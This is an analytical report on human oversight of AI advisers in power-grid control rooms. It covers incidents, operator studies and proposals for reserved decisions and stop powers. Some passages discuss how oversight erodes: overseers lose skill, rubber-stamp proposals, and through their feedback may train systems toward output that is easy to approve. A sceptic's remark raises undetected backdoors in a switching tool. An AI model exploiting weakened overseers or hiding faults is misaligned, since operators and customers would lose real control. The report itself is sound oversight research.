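Red Eléctrica had an expert on the panel, though specialists from two unaffected TSOs led it. The panel said it was not assigning legal responsibility. Some facts are still in dispute. In apd.cat's *Red Eléctrica denies failures in the blackout and defends that the restoration* (2026), the company's president, Beatriz Corredor, complains that important data were still not public a year after the blackout.

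### Eight and a half minutes in the Czech Republic

On 4 July 2025, Czech operators had more time and spent much of it searching for a remedy. According to ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in Czech Republic on 4 July 2025* (2025), a major line failed at 11:51:08 after a cable broke. The latest check had predicted that losing this line would load a smaller one, V208, to 98.2% of its limit. But several power plants also lost output, and V208 was at 126% by 11:52 and later reached 143%.

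The operators first looked for a way to relieve the line by switching, but couldn't find one as conditions worsened. They then simulated redispatch and judged it would take too long. At 11:59:44, an operator disconnected V208 to save it from permanent damage. The remaining connections to the area opened about three seconds later, and the isolated area collapsed within 780 milliseconds. Automatic load shedding couldn't make up for a shortage of about 1,800 MW. The collapse cut off 28% of the country's demand and, according to oEnergetice.cz's *International experts confirm ČEPS analysis, last year's blackout was a combination of*, affected around one million customers.

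This is close to the hot-afternoon case, with an overloaded line and minutes to find a remedy. An adviser that searched in three seconds could have left the operators more than eight minutes to judge its proposals, if a workable one existed. It might also have warned them about disconnecting V208. V208 was carrying about 1,035 amperes at 220 kV, equivalent to roughly 570 amperes at 400 kV, and one of the remaining connections was already carrying about 2,310 amperes. If all of V208's load had moved to that connection, the total would have been about 2,880 amperes, the level at which its relay was set to open after three seconds.

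But the adviser would have needed better data than the operators had. Some of the plants that lost output were on local grids and sent the TSO no live readings. A large unit at the Ledvice power plant had stopped producing, but its circuit breaker stayed closed as if the unit were still running. The operators phoned the plant's owner to ask about it at 11:58:25, 79 seconds before they disconnected the line.

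## Workload, awareness and reliance on AI advice

Extra minutes from an AI adviser would have helped the Czech operators only if they had used the time to understand what was happening on the grid and still had the skill to tell a good proposal from a bad one. The five-part test of real authority covers the first condition under independent information and the second under competence.

### How workload, awareness and skill affect one another

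Workload is the effort a task demands of a person. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening in a system, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. On the hot afternoon, the operator perceives that a line is at 108% of its limit, understands that the extra load came from the failed line, and anticipates what would happen if another line failed.

Operators become less aware of what is happening when they have too much work or too little. *Being in Control*, a thesis on Nordic control rooms (Svensson, 2025), explains that too much information strains working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. An operator busy reading forty alarms has little capacity left to work out what they have in common. During long quiet periods, attention drifts, and the operator then needs time to catch up.

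An experienced grid operator recognises patterns that a beginner has to reason out, and so has more attention to spare. But operators build that skill through practice, and a good AI tool takes over some of the work they would have practised on. If the tool then fails, the operator has to do a task that used to be routine but is now hard, which leaves less attention for the rest of the grid.

Researchers measure workload and awareness in several ways, all of them incomplete.

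| Method | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Ratings of mental, physical and time demands, performance, effort and frustration | People rate the effort they remember |
| Heart-rate variability | Variation in the time between heartbeats, which usually shrinks as mental workload rises | Stress and movement affect it too |
| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Self-ratings of the situation's demands, the attention available and the person's understanding | People can't rate what they failed to notice |
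| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | Answers to questions about the situation while the task is still running | The questions can interrupt the work or point to what matters |
| Eye tracking | Where people look and for how long | Looking at a number isn't the same as understanding it |
| Control-room logs | Alarms, screens opened, actions and their timing | The reasons for an action are missing |

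The standard SART score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

where demand is how unstable and complex the situation seems, and supply is how much attention the person has for it. A tool that made the afternoon feel five points less demanding would therefore raise the score by five points, even if the operator understood nothing more about the grid. For this reason it helps to have mid-task questions as well as ratings.

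### The 2024 control-room experiment

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) used nearly all of these methods to compare people with and without AI advice. The 47 participants, students with limited knowledge of control rooms, ran a simulated chemical plant rather than a power grid. The plant made formaldehyde from methanol and air.

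Both groups had an alarm list, diagrams of the plant and written procedures on screen. One group also had a box with suggestions from an AI system. A probabilistic model identified the likely fault, sometimes before any alarm, and selected the relevant step of the procedure. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, calculated the exact control setting. The software displayed that setting only if it fell within the range the probabilistic model classed as reasonable. Participants acknowledged a suggestion by pressing a button and then carried it out by hand, so they kept final authority. The paper reports 23 people in the group without AI and 25 in the group with it, which adds up to 48 rather than 47.

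Each participant worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes:

- The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand.
- The main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup and reduce the pump's power in the meantime.
- A cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor and set off a flood of alarms. Nobody could repair it from the control room, so the participant had to keep the reactor's temperature under control while a field worker dealt with the fault.

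Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, and filled in NASA-TLX, SART and SPAM questionnaires. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 and averaged it over the three scenarios. They compare the groups in a chart with a description but give no group averages or significance tests, so the results show the direction of each difference but not its size.

| Measure | Group with AI, compared with the group without |
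|---|---|
| Task load (questionnaires, including NASA-TLX) | Lower |
| Situational awareness (SART and SPAM) | Lower |
| Time to react, respond and recover | Shorter |
| Accuracy of control settings | Higher |
| Number of alarms | Lower |
| Plant diagrams opened | Fewer |
| Recovery of the plant and severity of the consequences | Nearly the same |
| Overall performance | Lower in the results section, higher in the discussion |

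The eye-tracking data fit the questionnaires. During critical alarms, people with AI support looked more at the suggestion and the control they had to adjust than at the written procedure. They also held their gaze longer and made smaller, slower eye movements, which Abbas and colleagues interpret as a sign of more focused thinking or possibly of a less demanding task.

The paper's abstract and conclusion give its main finding as an increase in situational awareness with AI support, but its results and discussion say that awareness was lower. The results section is more reliable because it reports each measure separately. But an experiment with two groups of about 24 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.8 standard deviations or more, which is large. The lower awareness is plausible but should be tested again.

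It is also unclear how much harm the lower awareness did. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and never planted a bad one, so participants lost nothing by trusting them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the students with AI would have missed more errors, which is what matters most for an operator with final authority. Abbas and colleagues interpret the smaller number of diagrams opened as a sign that the AI made the problem simpler, but it could equally mean that participants gathered less information of their own and so had less with which to challenge the AI.

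Among the students with AI support, those who followed the suggestions more closely scored higher on awareness and recovered the plant better, but they also reported a higher workload. So people can follow advice closely and still understand the situation. The result is only a correlation, though, and more capable students may have both followed the suggestions more closely and understood the situation better.

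Checking AI advice independently seems to take effort. One participant who compared the AI's suggestions with the written procedures took longer to recover, had more alarms and reported a higher task load than another who relied on the AI. A comparison of two people is very weak evidence, but a TSO that wants operators to check proposals should expect them to be slower.

The closest thing to a replication is *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), in which the same team used the same simulator and scenarios with 92 participants in four groups of 23. The groups had basic alarms, filtered alarms, filtered alarms with on-screen procedures, or all of these with AI support. This design is better because it can separate the benefit of AI from the benefit of filtering the alarms. However, two of the groups had the same equipment as the groups in the 2024 experiment and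 were almost the same size, so the two papers may share some data. The participants were again mostly students, with an average age of 25. An independent team would need to repeat the comparison with working operators and include some wrong advice.

### What grid operators report

Most of the evidence from grid control rooms is opinion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes AI decision support in the control rooms of transmission system operators as "still in its infancy" and counts GridOptions among the first such tools in use, so few operators have long experience with AI advice.

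Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026), in *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators, who regarded automation as essential but worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Svensson's thesis gives detailed figures from what appears to be the same questionnaire. Twelve of the 15 expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient, nine were optimistic about such tools, and nine were dissatisfied with the tools they already had. The 15 were not a random sample, since they chose to answer after their employers passed the questionnaire on. Even in a random sample, nine out of 15 would be compatible with a true share between about 36% and 80%.

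The comments are more informative than the percentages. One operator complained that many alarms have the same priority, which makes it hard to know which to react to. Another said that new tools usually go into use before they are fully tested, and that training is sometimes just "learning by doing". A third wondered whether operators would stay practised in manual procedures or forget how to work without automation.

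Wind and solar power had made these operators' work busier, and the Nordic market was moving from hourly to 15-minute trading periods. One operator wrote that everything would have to be automated, because nobody could do the current manual work every quarter of an hour. The operators were already overloaded, and they saw boredom and loss of skill as future concerns.

Interviews at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden found similar worries. For *Navigating the Future Control Room*, Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024) spoke to 16 specialists, most from nuclear power and only three from TSOs. Eleven thought more automation could turn operators into observers, and six were concerned about preserving skills and knowledge. The specialists know control rooms well, but their concerns were predictions.

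*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a pilot study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, that measured performance on a simulated grid. The only participant, chosen for his expertise, was given seven scenarios in which the loss of a line or transformer would breach the grid's limits. He solved each one with and without ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommended remedies.

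He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, though the overall difference in time was not statistically significant. He said it took longer to interpret the tool's advice than to solve the problem himself. For example, ACAT identified substations by number, while operators know them by name. It also recommended load shedding too often, and he found remedies that didn't require it. In five scenarios, he trusted the tool less than his written procedures on every measure.

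The study also shows why one measure of workload isn't enough. Heart-rate variability indicated a higher workload with ACAT in at least three scenarios, but the participant's own ratings hardly changed.

His distrust wasn't always justified. Wenskovitch and colleagues scored how much he altered the grid in each solution, with lower scores for smaller changes. In one scenario he scored 491 with ACAT and 568 without it. He had used ACAT first, so he couldn't have improved by remembering an earlier solution. With one participant and an immature tool, the pilot study is weak evidence about operators in general, but it is a counterexample to the idea that people always defer to machines. This expert knew load shedding was a last resort and had the skill to find something better.

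### Ironies of automation

He had that skill because he had learned to solve such problems without the tool. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes what happens when automation removes the opportunity to learn. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the irony: the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skills and awareness fade. The operator is then least prepared for the rare situations the system can't handle.

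Operators lose skills over months or years, but they can lose awareness of the system's state within a shift, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. An operator who has rerouted power all evening knows which lines are close to their limits and why, while one who has watched software do it may know only that no alarms have sounded. If the software stops, the second operator has to work out the state of the grid before making any decision, and may have only a few minutes to do so.

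A better tool makes both problems worse. If a control room receives a wrong proposal about once in five years and ten operators share the work equally, each operator sees one about once in fifty years, which is longer than a career. Most would retire without ever catching a real error, so they could not learn from experience what the tool's errors look like.

Automation bias is a separate danger. It can lead an operator to accept a wrong recommendation, or to fail to act because the machine has given no warning. In 2003, for example, a FirstEnergy operator said that there was no problem without an alarm. Mitchell and colleagues also describe anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI if they see its answer before forming their own.

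### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper sets out a position and contains no new experiment. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reliable oversight requires attention, awareness of the situation, critical judgement and knowledge of the task.
2. Working with AI agents for long periods weakens these abilities, because people practise less and approve long streams of actions that they can't properly review.
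3. Overseers therefore get worse at their job by doing it.
4. If developers use those overseers' approvals to train the next system, they may reward output that is easy to approve rather than output that is right.

The evidence for these steps varies a good deal.

| Claim | What researchers observed | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| People lose skills they hand over to AI | Signs of lost skill among endoscopists after exposure to AI, in an observational study at several centres | That AI was the cause, and that overseeing an agent has the same effect as using an aid |
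| People think less critically when AI helps them | Weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model | That the effect lasts, and that it makes people worse at judging proposals |
| Overseers take shortcuts | Software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do | How many harmful actions get through as a result |
| Poor oversight trains worse systems | Users' preference for models that agree with them | Nearly the whole feedback loop, which the paper itself calls "potential" |

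The case for skill loss is stronger than the case for permanent damage to thinking. People are unlikely to keep a skill they no longer practise, whereas lower brain connectivity during a task may only mean that the task became easier, as arithmetic does with a calculator. The feedback loop is a reasonable warning about systems that learn from human ratings, but it doesn't apply to a switching tool that learns in a simulator unless the vendor starts training it on operators' clicks. A TSO could forbid that in the contract and have the vendor judge proposals by the line loadings that followed.

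Grid advice is also easier to review than the output of the software agents that Mitchell and colleagues mostly discuss. A coding agent may take hundreds of steps and produce more text than anyone can read, while a switching proposal is usually a short list of actions that the operator can test in a simulation. Fatigue from volume should therefore be less of a problem, at least until the tool makes many proposals an hour.

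One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. A TSO can at least control how often it updates its tools, but people may adapt to a very reliable tool by no longer checking it.

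Critics also say that better explanations and records of the AI's actions would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that people rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can be wrong or increase unjustified trust. Others expect oversight to become unnecessary as developers learn to make AI systems pursue the right goals. The paper calls this unproven and argues that failures are unavoidable in systems flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs. Even if the optimists are right, a TSO would need competent overseers until someone had shown it.

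### When lower awareness may be worth it

Awareness is useful mainly because it leads to better decisions, so some loss of awareness may be acceptable if advice improves them. In the 2024 experiment, students with AI support reacted faster and set the controls more accurately. Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues, in which 32 graduate students used a support system to choose the right procedure for faults in a nuclear plant. The system cut both errors and decision time by 25% and reduced mental workload.

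Operators without AI advice aren't always alert or fully aware of the state of the grid. In 2003, MISO's list of reported violations was so long that the important ones were hard to find. A tool that sorted such a list could increase awareness by leaving people time to telephone a neighbouring control room or look at the wider grid. In the 2024 experiment as a whole, participants who felt better supported tended to report a lower task load and higher awareness. But the group with AI scored lower on both task load and awareness, so cutting workload doesn't guarantee that people will use the freed attention to understand the situation. In the scenario with the flood of alarms, where help should have been most valuable, participants with AI had difficulty recovering the plant and following the suggestions precisely.

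Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the advice is bad and what happens then. Imagine that operators handle 90% of problems well without a tool. With good advice they handle 97% well. With bad advice they handle only 60% well, because they have lost track of the grid. If *q* is the share of cases with bad advice and a failure in those cases does *k* times the usual harm, the tool reduces total harm when

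0.07 × (1 − *q*) > 0.30 × *k* × *q*

If all failures are equally harmful, the tool is worth having unless its advice is bad in more than about 19% of cases. If failures after bad advice are fifty times as harmful, perhaps because they tend to come on the worst days, the limit falls to about one case in 215. A tool that is right 99% of the time would then do more harm than good, while one that is right 99.9% of the time would still be a clear improvement. These figures are invented, and the 60% would probably fall as the tool improved and operators practised less. But they show why a TSO needs to know how its operators perform when the advice is wrong, not only on average.

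### Design faults and lasting pressures

A problem is a design fault if a TSO or vendor could remove it without making the tool less reliable. Obvious examples are ACAT's use of numbers instead of substation names, alarms that all have the same priority, and tools introduced before anyone has tested them properly or trained the operators. Automatic systems that change the grid without a noticeable message also have a design fault, because poor feedback can leave operators unaware of what the automation is doing, as Svensson points out.

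The experiment with American radiologists suggests that some overreliance also comes from design. The students in the 2024 experiment may have neglected the written procedure partly because the suggestion box blinked whenever its contents changed. Putting the relevant measurements beside the suggestion might have led them to look at both, although nobody has tested this on that simulator.

Other pressures would remain even with a perfect display, and they grow as the tool gets better. Operators would meet fewer errors, do less of the work themselves and have less reason to check each proposal. Supervising a reliable machine would have these effects on careful people as well as careless ones. A TSO can restore manual skill by making operators practise without the tool, though this takes staff time and may make some decisions less efficient. Attention is harder to restore, because an operator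 who can still do everything by hand has little reason to look closely at the next proposal from a tool that hasn't been wrong for five years.

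## Which decisions to reserve and how to keep the authority real

Operators who have to approve everything end up checking very little, so a TSO should save their attention for the decisions where it does the most good. Four questions help to find those decisions:

1. Would there still be a reason for human authority if the adviser were flawless?
2. Does a person have time to decide?
3. Can that person check the advice independently?
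4. How severe would an error be, and could anyone reverse it?

### Four arrangements

A decision should be reserved for people if a reason for human authority over it would still apply even with a flawless AI adviser. People don't have to make such a decision during an emergency, and it is often better if they don't.

If no such reason would survive, the purpose of human approval is to catch errors. When the operator has no time to do that, automatic action within limits that people set beforehand works best. When the operator has time and can check the advice, earned autonomy makes sense, with a higher threshold if errors are severe or hard to reverse. When the operator has time but no independent way to check the advice, approval adds little protection, so the TSO should provide separate data or restrict the tool to actions that engineers have already tested.

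The fourth arrangement is a permanent power to stop, replace or redirect the system. People need it alongside the others because they may change their minds about what they want, even if the system has never failed.

Some decisions need both human judgment and automation. In load shedding, for example, people can choose in advance which loads to disconnect first and let relays or software carry out the disconnections.

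### Six grid decisions

The last column of this table is an original proposal, reasoned from the four questions. It doesn't summarise existing rules or any source's recommendations.

| Decision | Reason survives a flawless adviser? | Time to decide | Independent check | Effect of an error | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line protection | No | Milliseconds | Only of the settings, beforehand | Damaged equipment or a wider outage | Automatic within set limits |
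| Shunt-reactor switching | No | Seconds to minutes | Voltage readings from other substations | Usually reversible, but dangerous near the voltage limit | Automatic within set limits |
| Congestion relief | No | Minutes to a day | A simulation with separate data | Usually reversible, occasionally a cascade | Earned autonomy |
| Order in which customers lose power | Yes | Months for the order, seconds for the cut | Anyone can read the rule | Irreversible for people who come to harm | Reserved decision, carried out automatically |
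| Restoration after a blackout | For priorities, yes; for technical steps, no | Minutes to hours | Difficult if measurements are missing | A second collapse | Reserved priorities; earned autonomy for steps, with a very high threshold |
| Changing the AI's objectives | Yes | Weeks or months | Tests on past and simulated cases | Affects every later recommendation | Reserved decision |

Line protection has to act before anyone could approve it. The main argument against leaving it to machines is that they make mistakes. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) counts it as a misoperation when protection fails to act, acts late or acts when it shouldn't, and notes that misoperations tend to make outages worse. The North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026) reports that misoperations rose by about 5% in 2025 in a region covering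 much of the central United States and two Canadian provinces, though the rate stayed well below its five-year average. These mistakes are a reason for engineers to review the settings, as ReliabilityFirst does each year to look for root causes, but an operator still wouldn't have time to approve each action.

Shunt reactors belong in the same category because manual switching in Spain was too slow for the final rise in voltage. A local controller measures the voltage at one substation, while an operator knows what is happening across the region and might expect the voltage to fall again. That justifies letting operators adjust the controllers' thresholds ahead of time, but not making each switching action wait for them.

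Congestion relief, the problem in the hot-afternoon example, is the best candidate for earned autonomy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* similarly proposes exploring more advanced ways of sharing control for GridOptions, TenneT's switching adviser, only after the current version has "sufficiently demonstrated reliability, robustness, and explainability", but it doesn't define "sufficiently".

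Two hundred good proposals would not be enough. If a tool is wrong with probability *p*, the chance of *n* good proposals in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one proposal in a thousand is bad, a TSO would need about 3,000 good ones in a row, which would take fifteen years at two hundred a year. Simulated cases could supply most of them, but only for situations that the simulator represents correctly.

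A single update can also make a long record out of date. Operators have relied on automatic generation control for decades, but NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a company whose system sent invalid instructions to its power stations after a scheduled quarterly update, because of an error in translating the grid model. After an update to a switching tool or its grid model, the tool should go back to needing approval until it has passed its tests again.

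A sceptic could reply that no record rules out a backdoor, and that operators may be out of practice by the time one appears. Switching can also endanger nearby maintenance crews. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a thesis based partly on observing TenneT's operators, notes that even routine switching therefore requires coordination with staff on site. A TSO could reduce both risks by letting the tool act alone only when it chooses from a list of tested layouts, a separate program confirms that the N-1 criterion still holds, and nobody is working at the substation. Some risk from a hidden fault would remain, and a TSO that finds it unacceptable should keep the approval step.

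The order in which customers lose power should be a reserved decision because it needs a public mandate. The most serious objection is that a fixed order is crude. An AI adviser might have data on which homes are using a breathing machine that evening, and could save someone a rota would put at risk. But a regulator can write such exceptions into the rule, for example by requiring the software to spare everyone on an up-to-date medical register wherever it can, so that the adviser's better information is used to carry out a choice people have made.

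Public authorities can decide in advance which hospitals, waterworks and districts should get power back first after a blackout. Choosing which power station to start or which line to reconnect next is mostly technical, so an AI could in principle earn the right to decide it, but blackouts are too rare to provide much of a record of its performance. Koster also reports that in an emergency or a blackout, TenneT's operators can give orders to power producers without their consent, so an AI that ran the restoration would be giving orders to other companies.

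For now, operators should approve each step. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents for power grids and other systems, describes an agent called GAIA that also leaves final decisions to human dispatchers. The objection is that approvals take time. If approval added one minute to each of 120 steps, some customers would wait two more hours for power, which could endanger those who rely on medical equipment.

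Changes to the AI's objectives should be reserved because whoever sets them influences thousands of later recommendations. Reserving every change could delay routine corrections, and a regulator doesn't need to hold a hearing on whether a switching tool should penalize an extra switching action slightly more. A practical test is whether the change affects who bears a burden or a risk. The TSO's managers could approve a correction that only helps the tool keep lines within their limits. A change from counting person-hours to counting business losses should go to the regulator. So should a change that saves money by running lines closer to their limits, because customers would bear the additional risk.

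The power to stop, replace or redirect the system applies to all six decisions, but it can't always be an immediate off switch. Engineers should be able to replace or reset a relay between faults, since switching it off during one would leave the line unprotected. A switching tool can go back to giving advice only. A frightened or deceived person might switch off a system that is keeping the grid stable. Requiring a second person to agree would reduce this risk but also delay a justified stop.

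### Showing several options

Most advisers give the operator a recommendation to accept or reject. GridOptions shows a range of plans, with evidence for and against each, and leaves the choice to the operator. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it produces them:

1. It takes the next day's forecasts and calculates the line loadings for many possible layouts of an area with nine controllable substations, including the loadings after a failure.
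2. It looks for layouts that stay within limits for as many hours as possible.
3. It weighs aims such as low line loading and little switching in many different ways. For each weighting, it finds the best sequences of layouts for the day.
4. It groups similar plans and selects about 20 to 30 that differ in the substations they use or in what they do best.
5. It tests the selected plans in the simulator that the control room already uses.

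The operator sees a table showing each plan's highest line loading for every hour and the number of substations the plan changes, with high loadings marked in yellow and red. The operator can then open detailed calculations or a drawing of a substation. Because the tool tries many weightings, its developers don't have to fix a single trade-off between safety margin and effort. A fairly simple plan often reduces the loading of congested lines by 10% to 20%.

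The first version in the control room gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans instead of new ones every day. Daily plans would have taken too long to calculate, and operators would have had to understand each unfamiliar one thoroughly before using it. TenneT planned to update the list about once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. A fixed list may miss the best plan for a particular day, but it lets operators do much of their checking without time pressure. It could also serve as the list of tested layouts that a tool might first be trusted to choose from on its own.

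Operators can't choose a good plan that is missing from the list. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* presents a newer method that finds every best trade-off for a heavily congested day. It takes under three minutes once software has calculated the line loadings. On the same problem, an approximate search that scales better missed plans that removed all the overloads with little switching. Even the complete list covers only line loading and doesn't guarantee safe voltages or stability, so an operator could choose carefully among plans that all share a danger the list doesn't show.

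*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator worked through eleven small tasks in the control room and answered questions about trust. Three then did broader tasks and rated the tool's usability and their workload.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
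| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |

Four of the eight completed every task without help, and nobody failed any. The workload score is less impressive than it looks because two of the three operators who gave it took part because they had done especially well on the earlier tasks, and an arranged session is calmer than a shift with several problems at once. Some of the evaluators had also helped build the tool.

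The test's most serious gap for judging final authority is that it included no poor advice. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest including some in future tests. They expect a choice of plans to reduce both excessive and insufficient reliance on AI, but their results can't confirm it. They did observe that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches a plan would use. This may be a sensible expert shortcut or the way people stop checking. A test with a wrong drawing could help show which it is.

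### Sharing the work according to the time available

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes changing the roles of the operator and the AI depending on how much time is available. As the moment of action approaches, forecasts become more certain, but operators have less time to think. The proposal is based on two sessions in TenneT's control room, where operators explained their reasoning as they worked. They took up to twenty steps to work through GridOptions, a decision-support tool, which is reasonable the evening before action is needed but too slow when a line is already overloaded.

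| | Real time | Same day | Day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Operator's role | Limits the search to a region and a few minutes, then chooses a plan | Sets priorities, keeps the parts of a plan that work and asks for additions | Compares forecasts and looks for patterns |
| AI's role | Searches quickly within those limits | Builds up plans in stages and warns when one stops working | Finds plans for different forecasts and tests them against each other |
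| Result | One plan to use now | A set of plans for different developments | Groups of plans, with no commitment yet |

Suppose forecasts for tomorrow disagree about where the wind will be strongest. The operator asks the AI for a plan under each of two forecasts, then has it test each plan under the other forecast. If one plan works reasonably well under both, the operator can keep it ready and wait for better information. On the day, the operator might set the layout of one substation and ask the AI which second change would deal with the remaining overload. By the time an overload occurs, the operator has already compared several remedies and knows why some fail.

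This design could make the operator's authority more real, because the operator helps define the problem as well as judging the answer. But it can be too slow. In the real-time example, the operator allows the search up to five minutes, which would be half the time available on the hot afternoon, and no version of the design would have been fast enough for the last 22 seconds in Spain. An operator who limits the search to the wrong region may also exclude the best remedy.

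Nobody has yet tested the design with working operators. Koster's thesis, which developed it, reports that staff shortages and the critical nature of the work made it impractical for them to take part, so two experts reviewed the screens in hour-long sessions instead. One of them, the lead engineer of the optimisation tool, questioned whether operators should steer the search at all and thought it should ideally run on its own once people had set its limits. That would be faster, but operators would lose the practice and understanding they gain from steering.

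Koster also found that operators checked the software's output against other tools before acting, because they bore the responsibility. The checks took time, partly because forecasts were one to three hours apart and the information was spread over many systems. The thesis favours combining everything in a single interface, which would make checking easier but could make the checks less independent if the same software selects and summarises everything the operator sees. A TSO that adopts one should keep some raw measurements on a separate display with its own data connection.

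### Keeping operators able to decide

A good design can deteriorate after installation, often for non-technical reasons. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) traced 67 of 203 control-room software failures to management and organisation, more than to any other category. The five measures below cost money every year, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

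The cheapest measure is an independent check that the alarms work. NERC's *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, a binding standard, requires regional coordinators to have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm processor fails, and procedures for showing operators the quality of the incoming data. The standard doesn't specify that the monitor must run on separate equipment, but a simple one could send a test alarm every minute and sound a buzzer on separate equipment if the alarm didn't arrive. At FirstEnergy in 2003, this would probably have alerted operators within a minute or two, though that evidence comes from reconstructing a past failure rather than from a trial. The monitor would need some equipment and maintenance, and would occasionally give false warnings. An AI adviser needs a similar check, because a screen with no proposals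 could mean that the grid is fine or that the adviser has stopped working.

Operators also need to practise without the adviser. NERC recommends drills for when both the energy management system and the decision-support tools are unavailable. FERC and NERC have also studied how to restore the grid without such systems, according to BIC Magazine's *FERC, NERC issue report on grid restoration absent SCADA, EMS*. Practice takes training time and gives up the tool's benefit on those days, though that benefit may be modest. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* found in example cases that existing planning already achieved about 70% of the theoretically possible improvement from switching. If operators did equally well by hand, working without the tool one day in ten would give up at most 30% of the possible improvement on a tenth of days, or about 3% overall.

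The evidence that practice works is indirect. Companies reported 220 partial or complete failures of energy management systems to NERC from 2018 to 2020. The failures typically lasted about an hour, and none led to customers losing power. Control rooms can evidently cope without some of their tools for a while. But many of these failures were partial, and the figures don't show how much drills helped.

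Planting wrong advice in simulator exercises is the most direct way to measure *h* and *f*, the rates at which operators reject wrong and right proposals. Suppose a TSO plants 100 wrong proposals and operators reject half. The margin of error for *h* is then about ten percentage points. Operators will be unusually alert if they know that many proposals are wrong, so the TSO might make only one in twenty wrong. The exercise would then need 2,000 proposals. At three minutes each, that is 100 hours, or ten hours for each of ten operators. The 1,900 right proposals would give *f* to within about one point if it is near 5%. Each operator would see only ten wrong proposals, too few to measure individual values of *h* well.

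Researchers already have suitable methods. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) records people's decisions before and after they see the AI's advice, so it can detect when someone abandons a correct judgement for a wrong recommendation. A count of final decisions would miss this. *CRiDiT* (2026) tracks whether people accept, reject or query an AI's output and compares their trust with an estimate of how trustworthy the system is, but only 15 people took part. Neither study shows that planted errors keep grid operators alert over months. A TSO should avoid punishing operators who miss planted errors, because fear of punishment might lead them to reject good advice too.

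Staffing is the most expensive measure. Keeping one extra position filled around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each person works about 1,650 hours, that means more than five full-time salaries, before allowing for training. The extra person gives operators time to make independent checks, attend exercises and rest. The shortages that kept TenneT's operators out of the design study suggest a TSO may struggle to find these people even if it can pay them. There is also no good measurement of how many more bad proposals a second operator would catch, so it makes sense to run the planted-error exercise with one operator and with two before deciding.

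Finally, control rooms need a fallback for when the operator can't respond, perhaps because of illness or several emergencies at once. The software could alert a second person, then carry out a fixed protective action that engineers approved beforehand, such as a prepared redispatch, rather than execute the AI's latest proposal by default. *A Conceptual Framework* covers the opposite failure, where a highly automated system develops a fault and people must be able to take over at a lower level of automation. Both fallbacks need regular tests. NERC's guide describes an incomplete switch to backup network equipment that left a company without monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until it moved to its backup control centre. The drawbacks are the engineering work, the testing and the occasional action that turns out to be unnecessary.

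### Who may change a permanent rule

Only people who have a mandate for that kind of decision and are not under pressure from the emergency in progress should be able to change a rule. A regulator or legislature should control the order in which customers lose power, and any change to the AI's objectives that shifts burdens between customers. Engineers can adjust limits for relays and reactors within criteria the regulator has approved. Only a legislature should be able to remove the power to stop or replace the AI. The operator on shift, the vendor and the AI should not be able to change any of these rules, and the software should enforce this.

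NERC's alarm standard is a working example of such a procedure. NERC's board adopted it in May 2016, and FERC approved it that September but ordered a higher risk rating for one of its requirements. The board adopted the correction in November, and FERC approved it on 14 December. Even this small change took almost twelve weeks and required both bodies to agree. That is too slow for an emergency but quick enough for deciding whether operators should keep the approval step for years to come.

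Anyone who proposes to end a human right of approval should have to publish the tool's record, the operators' measured *h* and *f*, the situations that the record doesn't cover, and a tested way to restore that right. In an emergency, the rule could let two named officials suspend it for a few hours, with automatic expiry and a public explanation afterwards.

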